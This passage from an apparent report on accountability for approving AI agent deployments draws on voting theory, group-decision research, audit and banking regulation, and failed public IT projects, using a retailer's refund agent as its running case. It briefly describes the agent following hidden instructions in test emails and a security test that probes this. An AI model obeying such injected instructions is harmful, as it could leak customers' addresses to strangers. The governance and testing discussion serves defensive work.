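If the three members vote on each condition and let those results decide, they approve an agent that all three think should not run. If they vote only on whether the agent should run, they reject it unanimously, even though each condition has a majority who think the agent meets it. The two methods give opposite results even though none of the three has been careless or illogical.

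The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts. In their example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. One judge doubts that the contract was valid, another doubts that it was breached, and the third accepts both. A majority accepts each condition, but only one judge thinks the defendant is liable.

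List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that any group that takes a majority vote on each of several connected questions can end up with views that contradict one another, even if no member's views do. This problem is more general than the court's, which is choosing between two ways of voting, and Mongin (2012) insists on distinguishing the two problems.

Other voting rules don't solve the problem either. List and Pettit proved that if a rule works for any combination of consistent individual views and treats all members alike and all questions alike, it can't guarantee that the group's views will be consistent, answer every question and include whatever follows from them.

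An example with two conditions and three approvers shows why. Suppose one approver thinks the agent is secure and lawful, another thinks it is only secure, and the third thinks it is only lawful. Then the statements "it is secure", "it is lawful" and "it is not both" each have two supporters. A group that treats all members alike and all questions alike can only count supporters, so it must accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it has rejected "it is not both", so it must accept that the agent is both secure and lawful. But that means accepting "it is secure", which it has also rejected.

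### What it costs to avoid the result

A company can escape the contradiction by giving up one of these requirements.

| Rule | What happens to the refund agent | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three decides | It doesn't run | The other two count only if she listens to them |
| Vote on the conditions and draw the conclusion | It runs | The panel can overrule every one of its members |
| Vote only on whether it should run | It doesn't run | The panel may be unable to agree on a reason |
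| Accept only what everyone agrees on | It doesn't run | The panel often has no view at all |

List and Pettit warn that a group requiring unanimity would usually be unable to act. That matters less for deployment approval, because an unapproved agent can stay off. A large majority can also be enough. A group voting on k questions avoids contradiction if it accepts only statements supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members. The retailer's seven-member AI committee has four questions (three conditions and a conclusion), so it would need six votes to accept a statement.

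The problem also disappears if the approvers differ only in how cautious they are, because the approver in the middle then always agrees with the majority. But a company picks specialists because they worry about different things, so they are unlikely to differ only in caution.

The retailer's original sign-offs resembled a separate vote on each condition, with only one voter per condition. Suppose the lawyer is satisfied about privacy law but thinks the security tests were too limited, the security lead doubts that the agent pays the right amounts, and the operations manager doubts that it is lawful. All three can sign for their own fields, and the agent runs even though none of them would have approved it alone. Ignoring the lawyer's opinion on security may be sensible, since the security lead probably knows more about it, but the retailer then misses whatever the lawyer had noticed.

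A signature also doesn't record how sure the signer is. List and Pettit's theorem covers only yes-or-no judgments. If seven approvers are each 80% sure that their own condition holds, and the conditions are unrelated, the chance that all seven hold is about 21%. So every approver can sign honestly even though the agent probably fails at least one condition.

The theorem shows that a panel can contradict itself, but it doesn't show that this happens often. When most approvers share the same view on every question, the voting method makes little difference.

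### Why groups discuss what everyone knows

A voting rule can only combine what the approvers already think. A meeting could do better if the security lead told the others what she knows. Psychologists test whether groups share information this way by giving them a *hidden profile*, a task in which all the facts together favour one option, but the facts each member starts with favour another.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while his rivals had four of each. (The rest were neutral.)

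In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, the researchers gave each member all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, divided so that the four members together had all eight. The researchers had warned these members that their information might differ. Among the fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the others.

Discussion mostly strengthened the mistake rather than correcting it. In the groups whose facts favoured candidate B, 61% of members preferred him beforehand and 75% did afterwards. Members had privately recorded their preferences before they met, but this didn't prevent the shift. Seven of these groups did choose the best candidate, and all seven included at least two people who already preferred that candidate.

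Facts that everyone knows come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of seven approvers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all seven has a 92% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, and listeners reward them for it. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people thought more highly of a partner, and of themselves, when the partner's information supported the option they themselves already preferred.

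Groups may miss the best option even when their members share all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each person some of the facts, then a written discussion containing all of them. People still hardly ever found the best option, because they judged the new facts in light of what they already preferred. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that this effect alone would make almost half of all groups fail.

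Paying people to choose well doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants for choosing the best candidate, but groups still chose him less often than they would have by guessing.

### How large the effect is

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarizes the result: groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everyone had all of them. Nicholson and colleagues report from the same meta-analysis that groups decided better when they brought up more of their members' unique information (r = 0.56). The share of discussion spent on unique information was more weakly correlated with decision quality (r = 0.25). So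 a panel should care more about getting every fact mentioned once than about how long it discusses each.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, an earlier meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, pooled 72 studies covering almost 4,800 groups. Teams spent much more time discussing what everyone knew than what only one member knew, a difference of 1.38 standard deviations. They shared more when their members were similar and when more of them could have found the answer alone. The teams with the most to gain from sharing information therefore shared the least, which is a concern for a panel of specialists.

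In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately distributed the facts to mislead participants. In an ordinary approval, the facts everybody knows may favor the right decision. Stasser and Titus's fully informed groups did better than their members had alone, only 67% of whom had preferred A before discussion. According to *Process gains in group decision making*, groups with hidden profiles also outperform their members' average decision before discussion, though they fall well short of their potential. The participants are usually students with little at stake, while specialists may speak up more readily about their own subject.

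### A warning that only security knows

Suppose the retailer's seven approvers meet to discuss the original refund agent. They all know that it answers customers in minutes, handles 98% of test requests correctly and will save money. Only the security lead knows that it followed hidden instructions in three of 200 test emails. Only the lawyer knows that some customers have asked the retailer to keep their addresses secret from violent former partners. Only the operations manager knows that the agent can write to any email address.

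Each member sees several reasons to approve and one manageable problem. An error rate of three in 200 sounds small, the records are fine as long as nobody leaks them, and other software can send emails too. Together, these facts mean that a stranger could use the agent to find someone in hiding.

If the security lead mentions her test result, the others may treat it as a detail for the supplier to fix, because they already favour the launch and don't know the facts that make it dangerous. Separate sign-offs are worse, because the security lead may never learn what the lawyer knows.

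A panel of AI reviewers may not help. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found consistent failures when they first gave groups of language models hidden-profile tasks, and then built a benchmark of 65 such tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, but *Consilience* (August 2026) still described existing methods as partial solutions and warned that adding models or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee better reasoning. The retailer could instead give one model the whole file, if the specialists have written down what they know.

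### Group polarisation and groupthink

After discussion, groups often lean further in the direction their members already favoured, which psychologists call *group polarisation*. In 1961 James Stoner found that groups of management students recommended more risk than their members had alone. In later experiments, groups of cautious people became more cautious. In a 2000 study of about 500 mock juries, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman found that deliberation made juries harsher when their members already favoured severe punishment and more lenient when they favoured leniency.

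Polarisation is sometimes justified. Stasser and Titus give an example in which seven facts favour option A and four favour option B. Each of three people knows five of the facts for A and all four for B, so each slightly prefers A. After pooling their facts, they know all seven for A and should be more confident in it. If a board hears that a panel became surer during a meeting, it should ask which new facts came up. If there were none, the added confidence is not evidence that the agent is safe.

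The psychologist Irving Janis proposed a more specific theory, *groupthink*, in 1972 to explain disasters such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He argued that members of close-knit groups can value agreement so much that they keep their doubts to themselves and pressure anyone who speaks up. He thought this was more likely when a group is isolated, under stress, and led by someone who makes his wishes known.

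Later tests have supported only parts of Janis's groupthink theory. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers found that groups proposed more solutions and used more facts when their leader encouraged discussion, but that how close-knit they were made no difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared historians' accounts of political decisions and largely agreed with Janis about which groups had behaved badly. Poor procedures and leadership predicted that behaviour, but closeness and stress did not. In 1998 Roderick Kramer used newly available records to argue that political calculation explained the Bay of Pigs decision better than groupthink did.

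Janis's warning signs of groupthink are still useful, but his claim that closeness among members is its main cause has found little support in studies. Groupthink is an unlikely explanation for the retailer's seven signatures, because people who never meet can't put much pressure on one another. It would be a greater danger if they met and the chief executive began by saying that he had promised investors the savings.

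### When groups do better

Groups can be very good at combining independent judgements. If three approvers each have an 80% chance of judging correctly whether the agent should run, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. With seven approvers, it is right 97% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this result in 1785. It also means that a majority does worse than its members when each of them is wrong more often than right. If each of the seven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time.

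Voting separately keeps people from copying one another, but it doesn't reveal a hidden profile. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people all know the same two facts that point to a suspect's guilt, and each knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each would vote guilty by two facts to one. They would have to exchange facts to discover that together they have three for innocence and two for guilt.

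Groups also do well when one member can prove the answer to the rest. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle, compared with 75% of groups. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams share more information when a task has a demonstrable answer.

The flaw in the 500-euro limit is this kind of problem, because anyone can check the multiplication. No similar check can prove that the remaining risk is acceptable, but a panel can test many of the points its members disagree on. If the lawyer doubts that the agent would leak an address, the security lead can send the agent a hidden instruction during the meeting and see whether it does.

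Equal votes are a poor way to settle a technical question when members' abilities differ widely. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reviews experiments on simple visual judgements. Pairs of similar ability gained from deciding together, but unequal pairs did worse than their better member. A finance manager should therefore not outvote the security lead on whether a test for prompt injection was adequate.

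### How a panel can use what its members know

Writing down judgements before a meeting keeps members from copying one another, but it also gives them a position to defend. Sharing facts before revealing preferences seems to help. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of people found the best option when they didn't know what others in their group preferred, compared with 28% of those who did. In a version with real discussions, 40% of groups succeeded when they shared facts first, compared with 7% when they shared preferences first. Groups rarely start with facts unprompted. In Nicholson and colleagues' own study, 14 of the 17 groups whose recordings they analysed began by asking everyone for their choice.

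Telling group members who knows what also helps them bring out facts and make better decisions. The retailer could introduce the security lead as the only person who has seen the email tests, so the others know whom to ask.

Groups have made better decisions when their members really disagreed, but assigning people to disagree has had mixed results. When researchers assigned each member a different candidate to argue for, groups shared more facts but did not make better choices. In another study, appointing a devil's advocate improved decisions but caused more personal conflict.

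Nicholson and colleagues tested a *premortem*, in which a group imagines that its decision has failed and explains why. They had 56 groups of four students choose a university president, then imagine that the first year had gone badly and choose again. Of the 25 groups that had chosen wrongly, 44% switched to the best candidate. But 58% of the 31 groups that had chosen correctly switched to a worse one, so fewer groups were right at the end than at the start. A second study, with a harder task and a control group, had more encouraging results, and Nicholson and colleagues conclude that the exercise can help. A retailer that imagines only a leak may become too cautious, so it should also imagine that it rejected a sound agent and left customers waiting for their money.

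For the refund agent, each specialist could write down the most worrying thing they know and what their approval assumes about other departments' work. Everyone would read these notes before anyone gave an opinion. After a discussion, each approver would privately say whether the agent should run, all things considered, and which condition they doubt most.

In the three-approver example, the vote on the whole question would stop the launch, and the approvers' stated doubts would give the sponsor three specific problems to fix. If the company has a named owner, she can treat the vote as advice and launch the agent even if all three approvers vote against it, but she will know which doubts she has to answer.

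## Does naming a person improve decisions or supply someone to blame?

An owner who launches the refund agent over three objections knows that the board may ask her about each one. She may therefore examine the agent more carefully before she signs, or she may spend the time preparing a defence. She may also take the blame for something she couldn't control.

### What people do when they expect to explain themselves

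Psychologists usually study accountability by telling some participants that they will have to justify a judgement to somebody. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and found that the effect depends heavily on the circumstances. People think hardest, and most critically about their own reasoning, when they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people decided rather than a particular result.

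An experiment that Philip Tetlock published in 1983 shows why it matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgement. Participants read the same evidence from a murder case and then judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first, some read the evidence in his favour first, and others read the two kinds mixed together. People who didn't expect to justify their judgement gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. People who knew before reading that they would have to justify it did not. The order swayed people who learned this only after reading as much as it swayed those who never had to justify theirs.

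Being accountable therefore seems to have changed how people read the evidence. The third group had already made up their minds by the time they learned they would be accountable. The head of customer service usually hears about the refund agent's savings months before she sees any security tests. If the board wants her to read those tests with an open mind, it should tell her at the start of the project that it will question her.

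The effect of accountability also depends on whether people know their audience's views. In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their views on political issues. Those who expected to explain themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted their views towards that person's. Those who didn't know the listener's politics thought in more complex ways and considered more objections. People who had committed to a position before reporting their thoughts mostly defended it. If a chief executive has promised investors the savings, an owner who answers only to him knows his views and has a reason to find the agent safe.

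Holding people accountable for results can also make them stick with a bad decision. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) had students choose which of an invented beer company's products to support, told them it had sold badly, and let them divide more money between the products. Students put more into the failing product when they expected others to judge their results rather than how they had decided. If the board judges the owner only by whether the agent saves money, she has a reason to keep it running after the first leak in the hope that it pays off.

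Holding people accountable for their method doesn't always improve their judgement either. Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) had people make predictions from several pieces of information. Accountability for the process led to better judgements than accountability for outcomes when each piece simply added to the total, but not when the pieces mattered in combination. Process accountability may therefore help less with the refund agent, whose worst flaw is that it can both read private data and send emails.

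Accountable people may also take irrelevant facts too seriously. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict students' grades from useful facts, such as how many hours a student worked, mixed with useless ones. The useless facts had more influence on people who had to justify their predictions. An owner who wants to look thorough might give some weight to the supplier's certificates and awards, even though they contain no information about hidden instructions.

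Most of these experiments used students who risked a few minutes of embarrassment. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) tested people in a setting closer to their own work, putting account, research and creative staff from advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Brown found that accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall's (2015) review of research on accountability at work also lists studies linking it to flawed performance evaluations and wasted resources. Tetlock told Beck, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, that accountability virtually always influences decisions, "but it's not always good."

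Moving the owner's signature to the first page of the approval record is unlikely to help much. In 2012, Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed it at the top rather than at the bottom, but they could not replicate the result in 2020. The journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other scientists found evidence of fabricated data.

### Audit partners who sign their names

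Auditing provides a real-world test, because some countries changed whether the public learns who led an audit. The *engagement partner* runs the audit of a company's accounts and decides whether to approve them. British partners used to sign audit reports in their firm's name, but for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008 they have had to sign in their own names. The first reports signed this way appeared in 2009.

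*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Joseph Carcello and Chan Li, 2013) compared British audits before and after the signature requirement. Afterwards, companies had fewer *abnormal accruals*, which are gaps between profit and cash that normal business doesn't explain and that can mean managers have inflated profits. Fewer companies narrowly met a profit target, and auditors more often issued qualified opinions, which state an objection to the accounts. Audits also became more expensive.

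These findings are consistent with partners becoming more careful, but the new rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to worry about their clients. Accruals are also only an indirect measure of care. Allen Blay and colleagues (2014) studied a similar Dutch requirement that took effect before the crisis and found no clear change in audit quality.

In the United States, audit firms have had to name the partner leading each audit in a public filing since 31 January 2017, though the partner doesn't have to sign personally. In *What's in a Name?*, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) compared the affected companies with several unaffected groups and found no consistent evidence that the rule immediately improved audits or changed their price.

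The two countries may differ because signing a report feels more personal than appearing in a database. The new rule may also have added little because American partners already faced inspections and lawsuits. Or few people may have looked at the names. Marcus Doxey and colleagues (2021) found little sign that American investors reacted to learning who had run an audit. Being named in a register makes a person accountable in Bovens's sense only if somebody asks them questions.

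Partners were also a favourable group to test because they had authority and capacity before they were named. They ran the audits, could refuse to approve the accounts and had staff to check them. The refunds manager in the retailer's responsibility chart had neither authority nor capacity, and these studies give no reason to think that publishing her name would have improved her decisions.

### Executives who certify the accounts

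Accounting scandals at Enron and other companies led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

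Researchers disagree about whether investors found these certificates informative. Shortly before the Act passed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found no difference in how the market treated companies whose executives certified on time and those whose executives did not. Beverly Hirtle (2006) looked only at bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose when their executives certified, especially at banks that outsiders found hard to assess.

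Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the Act, companies manipulated their accruals less but did more to change their profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The second method is harder to call false, although it can cost shareholders more. The Act also created a new audit regulator and stricter rules on internal controls, so the certificates can't be the only cause of the change. The retailer could see a similar shift if its board questions the owner only about refunds. She might then keep wrong refunds low by setting the agent to reject doubtful claims, including many honest ones.

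Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion, was the first chief executive to face trial under the certification rules. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy argued that they had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge. He may have been telling the truth, but a rule that punishes executives only for fraud they knew about gives them a reason not to look for it.

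### Britain's rules for senior managers

In 2013, after the financial crisis and a scandal over rigged interest rates, a British parliamentary commission described the same problem in its report *Changing Banking for Good*. It found that senior bankers either claimed ignorance or said everyone had been party to a decision, so no individual was to blame. The commission called this "the *Murder on the Orient Express* defence", after the detective novel in which all the suspects are guilty, and the retailer's seven approvers could make the same argument.

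The *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* followed in 2016 for banks, and later for insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve the people in the most senior roles. Each has a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out the parts of the business they answer for, and the firm keeps a map of how the statements fit together. Under the certification part of the regime, firms must check each year that less senior staff in important roles are fit to do their jobs.

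A regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the activity in which it did so, and the manager didn't take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken these *reasonable steps*, but dropped the plan in 2016 before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they didn't.

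This test avoids two of the faults in the earlier examples. It is based on what the manager did rather than how things turned out, an approach Lerner and Tetlock's review supports. It also covers what the manager should have found out, which would weaken Scrushy's defence.

The clearest example is a technology launch at the bank TSB, which moved millions of customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. Many customers had trouble accessing their money for weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had relied on the supplier's assurances about its own readiness without making sure that TSB tested them properly. An independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May had also criticised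 TSB's board for not challenging the timetable, but Abarca was the only executive the regulators fined over the failure.

The regulators have published only a handful of fines against senior managers since 2016. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous letter-writer. The low number could mean either that the regime prevents misconduct or that regulators find cases hard to prove.

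Official evaluations are favourable but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on behaviour. But firms have a reason to give their regulator that answer, and the review did not compare them with similar banks outside the regime. A 2019 stocktake by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, also found that senior managers took accountability more seriously, but that many banks struggled to explain what breaking the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

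The government has since concentrated on reducing the regime's administrative burden, which it proposed in 2025 to halve. The first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. According to the FCA's *PS26/6*, a firm that needs a temporary replacement for a senior manager now has 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the candidate can do the job until the regulator decides. Previously, the firm had to obtain approval within 12 weeks. The FCA also added guidance on when firms may split a responsibility between managers. This is convenient for firms, but when two managers share a responsibility, each may rely on the other to meet it.

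### Applying the rules to AI

In October 2025, members of Parliament asked regulators who would be accountable for AI in a bank. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records David Geale of the FCA replying that "somebody is on the hook through the senior managers regime". When the committee's chair suggested the chief executive and the chief risk officer, Geale added that the person could be the head of the business unit. He saw no need for a new senior role for AI, and said that "I did not understand it" was no defence.

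That standard is demanding. A Bank of England official told the committee that only 34% of firms' managements felt they fully understood the models they used, and a colleague said 46% had a partial understanding. (The official later gave 34% as the share that did not fully understand, but the published survey supports his first statement.) Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, thought partial understanding could be enough for low-risk uses, but that a material risk required almost full understanding. Another witness said that knowing when a model had changed was one of the hardest parts.

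Geale said he knew of no case in which regulators had told a firm that its management had a poor grasp of its AI. He believed the FCA had the necessary tools because it had acted against a short-term lender that didn't understand its own algorithm.

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, the Treasury Committee concluded that regulators weren't doing enough about AI's risks, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance senior managers need before they can answer for harm that AI causes. The Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England all denied taking a "wait and see" approach, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

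In July 2026 Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive, completed the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). One of its seven recommendations is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that the review describes the senior managers' rules as an important safeguard because they make named individuals responsible. The rules stay the same, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, but CMS's *The Mills Review* notes that it is still unclear how "reasonable steps" applies to autonomous AI.

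The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a reprint of an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists governance and accountability as one of the three areas the examples cover. A media alert in Wraight (2026), *Data Quality for AI Governance*, says the FCA found weak oversight and unclear accountability. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect enforcement because the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Lawyers can profit when firms fear regulation or are confused by it, but Rundle's complaint is reasonable if managers still can't tell how much testing is enough.

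In November the FCA addressed AI agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator worries most about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange loans or invest. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) adds that the legal duties stay with the firm and its senior managers.

Suppose a British bank ran the refund agent and it emailed customers' addresses to strangers. The head of the business unit could not blame the model, and the FCA would ask what she had done to prevent the leak. If she had never asked about hidden instructions, the case against her would be strong. If she had seen 200 test emails and launched with the address rule in place, she would probably be safe, but no published case confirms that 200 emails are enough. The law firm HSF Kramer advises firms to keep evidence of their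 managers' reasonable steps and to monitor outcomes continuously instead of relying on checks at launch. The retailer is outside this regime, so its board would have to write its own standard for reasonable steps.

### When the owner is a crumple zone

The most serious objection to naming an owner is that she may take the blame for failures she couldn't prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

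One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up until the wings lost their lift. The crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

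Much of the press coverage blamed the pilots, who had made serious mistakes. Elish argues that the automation helped cause those mistakes. It did nearly all the routine flying, so the pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and then it disengaged and left them to fly the aircraft when it was hardest to fly. The pilots had full authority over the aircraft but lacked the capacity to exercise that authority in those few minutes.

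Elish bases her argument on a few chosen accidents, which can't show how often this happens. An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gives her argument some support. People read about crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car and both made a mistake. They tended to blame the human more. Amazon's description of the Kiro interruption as "user error" may be another instance.

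Whether the refund agent's owner would be a crumple zone depends on what she could have done. The four cases below are invented.

| What happened | What the owner could have done | Crumple zone? |
|---|---|---|
| She raised the daily cap to 200,000 euros without new tests, and fraudsters took all of it | Keep the lower cap | No |
| The clerk's checks found nine mistakes in a week, and she let the agent run | Stop it, as the approval record requires | No |
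| The supplier changed the model overnight and the agent paid out wrongly until morning. She had asked for advance notice of changes, but procurement wouldn't pay for it | Refuse to launch without the clause, if her refusal was final | Only if her refusal wasn't final |
| The chief executive told her by phone to drop the address rule, and her name stayed on the record | Object, and risk her job | Mostly |

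The last case is awkward because she could have refused. The board could fairly ask why she didn't report the call, but it should ask the chief executive first.

Supporters of a named owner can accept all of this and reply that naming someone is fair only if she has authority and capacity, and that a company that names someone without them has misused the idea. They are right, but someone has to check that the named person has both, since a company that wants a scapegoat is unlikely to say so.

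Existing rules only partly address whether the named person has the competence, authority and time to make the decision. British regulators assess senior managers' competence before approving them. A manager who lacked the power to prevent a failure could argue that no further steps were reasonable, but this defence helps mainly after the failure, when she may already have lost her job. The European AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence and authority, but doesn't require this of the people who approved those systems. The American rules on high-impact federal AI require an official to accept the risk, but don't require a check that the official had time to understand it.

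The retailer could run its own test by having the risk officer ask the owner, without warning, to stop the agent, and then time how long payments continue. If it takes her two days to find someone with access, she doesn't yet own the agent in practice. The risk officer could also give her a test report containing a serious failure and see whether she notices it before signing.

### What personal accountability costs

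An owner with the right powers may still refuse agents that the company ought to launch. Suppose an agent would save the retailer 300,000 euros a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of two million, an average of 20,000 euros a year. The retailer should want it. But the owner would get a bonus of 5,000 euros if it succeeds and lose a job worth 600,000 euros to her if it causes the loss. Her expected loss of 6,000 euros is more than the bonus, so she does better by refusing.

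Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter (2010) found something like this on a larger scale. After Sarbanes-Oxley, American companies took less risk than British and Canadian ones, spending less on research and investment and holding more cash. Again, the certificates were only one part of the Act. In Britain, Geale told the Treasury Committee that firms were adopting AI cautiously, and he thought senior managers' responsibility was the reason. He meant this as reassurance, but customers lost out if some of the uses that firms avoided would have helped them, and nobody seems to have measured how many would have.

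A reasonable-steps test reduces this problem, because an owner who has done her work shouldn't lose her job over bad luck. But she then has to prove she did the work, which encourages paperwork. After Sarbanes-Oxley, many chief executives asked their subordinates to sign certificates, and some of those subordinates asked their own subordinates to do the same. This can reveal problems if each signer checks something, but it can also recreate the retailer's seven signatures at the levels below the owner. A board can discourage this by asking the owner what she changed because of a test, since she can't easily answer that by pointing to a signature.

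Good candidates may also turn the role down or want more money for it. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang (2009) found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, American companies paid their directors more and the cost of insuring directors against lawsuits rose sharply. Directors also had more work to do, so the extra pay wasn't only for the risk. The study covers board members rather than the executives who certify accounts.

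Reluctance to be named can be useful if the company asks for the reasons. If the head of customer service won't sign because only IT operations can stop the agent, the retailer can give her the power to stop it before launch. If three suitable people refuse because they don't think anyone can control the agent, it would be a mistake to appoint a fourth who agrees because they need the promotion.

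## What failed public technology projects show about ownership

A launch can also go wrong when nobody independent challenges a suitable owner, when the project has no owner, or when staff who know about a danger can't reach whoever decides. Official inquiries into failed government technology can help distinguish these causes, because investigators read the emails and questioned the people involved. For each case, the useful questions are who approved the launch, who knew of the danger, who could have stopped it and who answered for it afterwards.

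### A website that nobody led

HealthCare.gov, the website where people in most American states buy private insurance under a 2010 health law, opened on 1 October 2013. Outages began within two hours, and six people managed to choose a plan that day. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the government's largest health insurance programmes, had been responsible for the project for almost three years.

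The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog, interviewed 86 people for a 2016 case study of HealthCare.gov and concluded that the most critical mistake was the lack of clear leadership. The project began in a small office whose director reported directly to the health secretary. When the department moved it to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) in January 2011, policy staff went to one division and technical staff to another, while other divisions handled contracts, the budget and communications. When investigators asked which division had led the project, staff named four different ones, and several people named posts that nobody had filled.

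The head of CMS had authority over the whole project but was also responsible for more than 85% of a $1.2 trillion departmental budget. No official below that level was in charge of the entire project.

Many people knew about the danger. CMS received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. The technology firm TurningPoint wrote 11 critical technical reports, which went only to technical staff. McKinsey reviewed the project's management in early 2013, and its recommendations went only to senior officials. The main technical manager said his staff didn't know what McKinsey had found. Each group held part of the evidence, as in the hidden-profile experiments, but here the agency itself had divided it.

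In late 2011 the White House's chief information officer recommended appointing a chief executive for the project. CMS put its chief operating officer in charge in early 2013, about nine months before launch, but did not announce the appointment or define the job. Staff told investigators that "the group sort of knew" about the appointment. CMS gave her little more to work with than the retailer gave its refunds manager. She still had to run the agency's operations, and she had no deputy until November.

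The contractors could also have spoken up more forcefully. CGI Federal, which built the core of the site, reported delays week after week from February 2012. Its managers later said they should have gone directly to the head of CMS instead of following the chain of command. When CMS leaders asked for a live demonstration a month before launch, the company showed them pictures of the screens.

According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, CMS leaders never formally discussed delaying HealthCare.gov. The law required only that insurance coverage begin by 1 January, but some staff thought it required the site to open on 1 October. On 24 September the agency's security chief objected that security testing was incomplete. Officials decided that someone more senior than the chief information officer should accept the risk, and the head of CMS signed a six-month authorisation on 27 September.

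This is roughly what a company would want when a reviewer objects, since the decision moved up to someone with more authority. But she had four days before the launch, and nobody had tested the system from end to end.

Health secretary Kathleen Sebelius told a congressional committee to hold her accountable for the "debacle", and announced her resignation the following April. Her statement satisfied the political demand for someone to take responsibility, but she had not managed the project and could explain only part of what had gone wrong.

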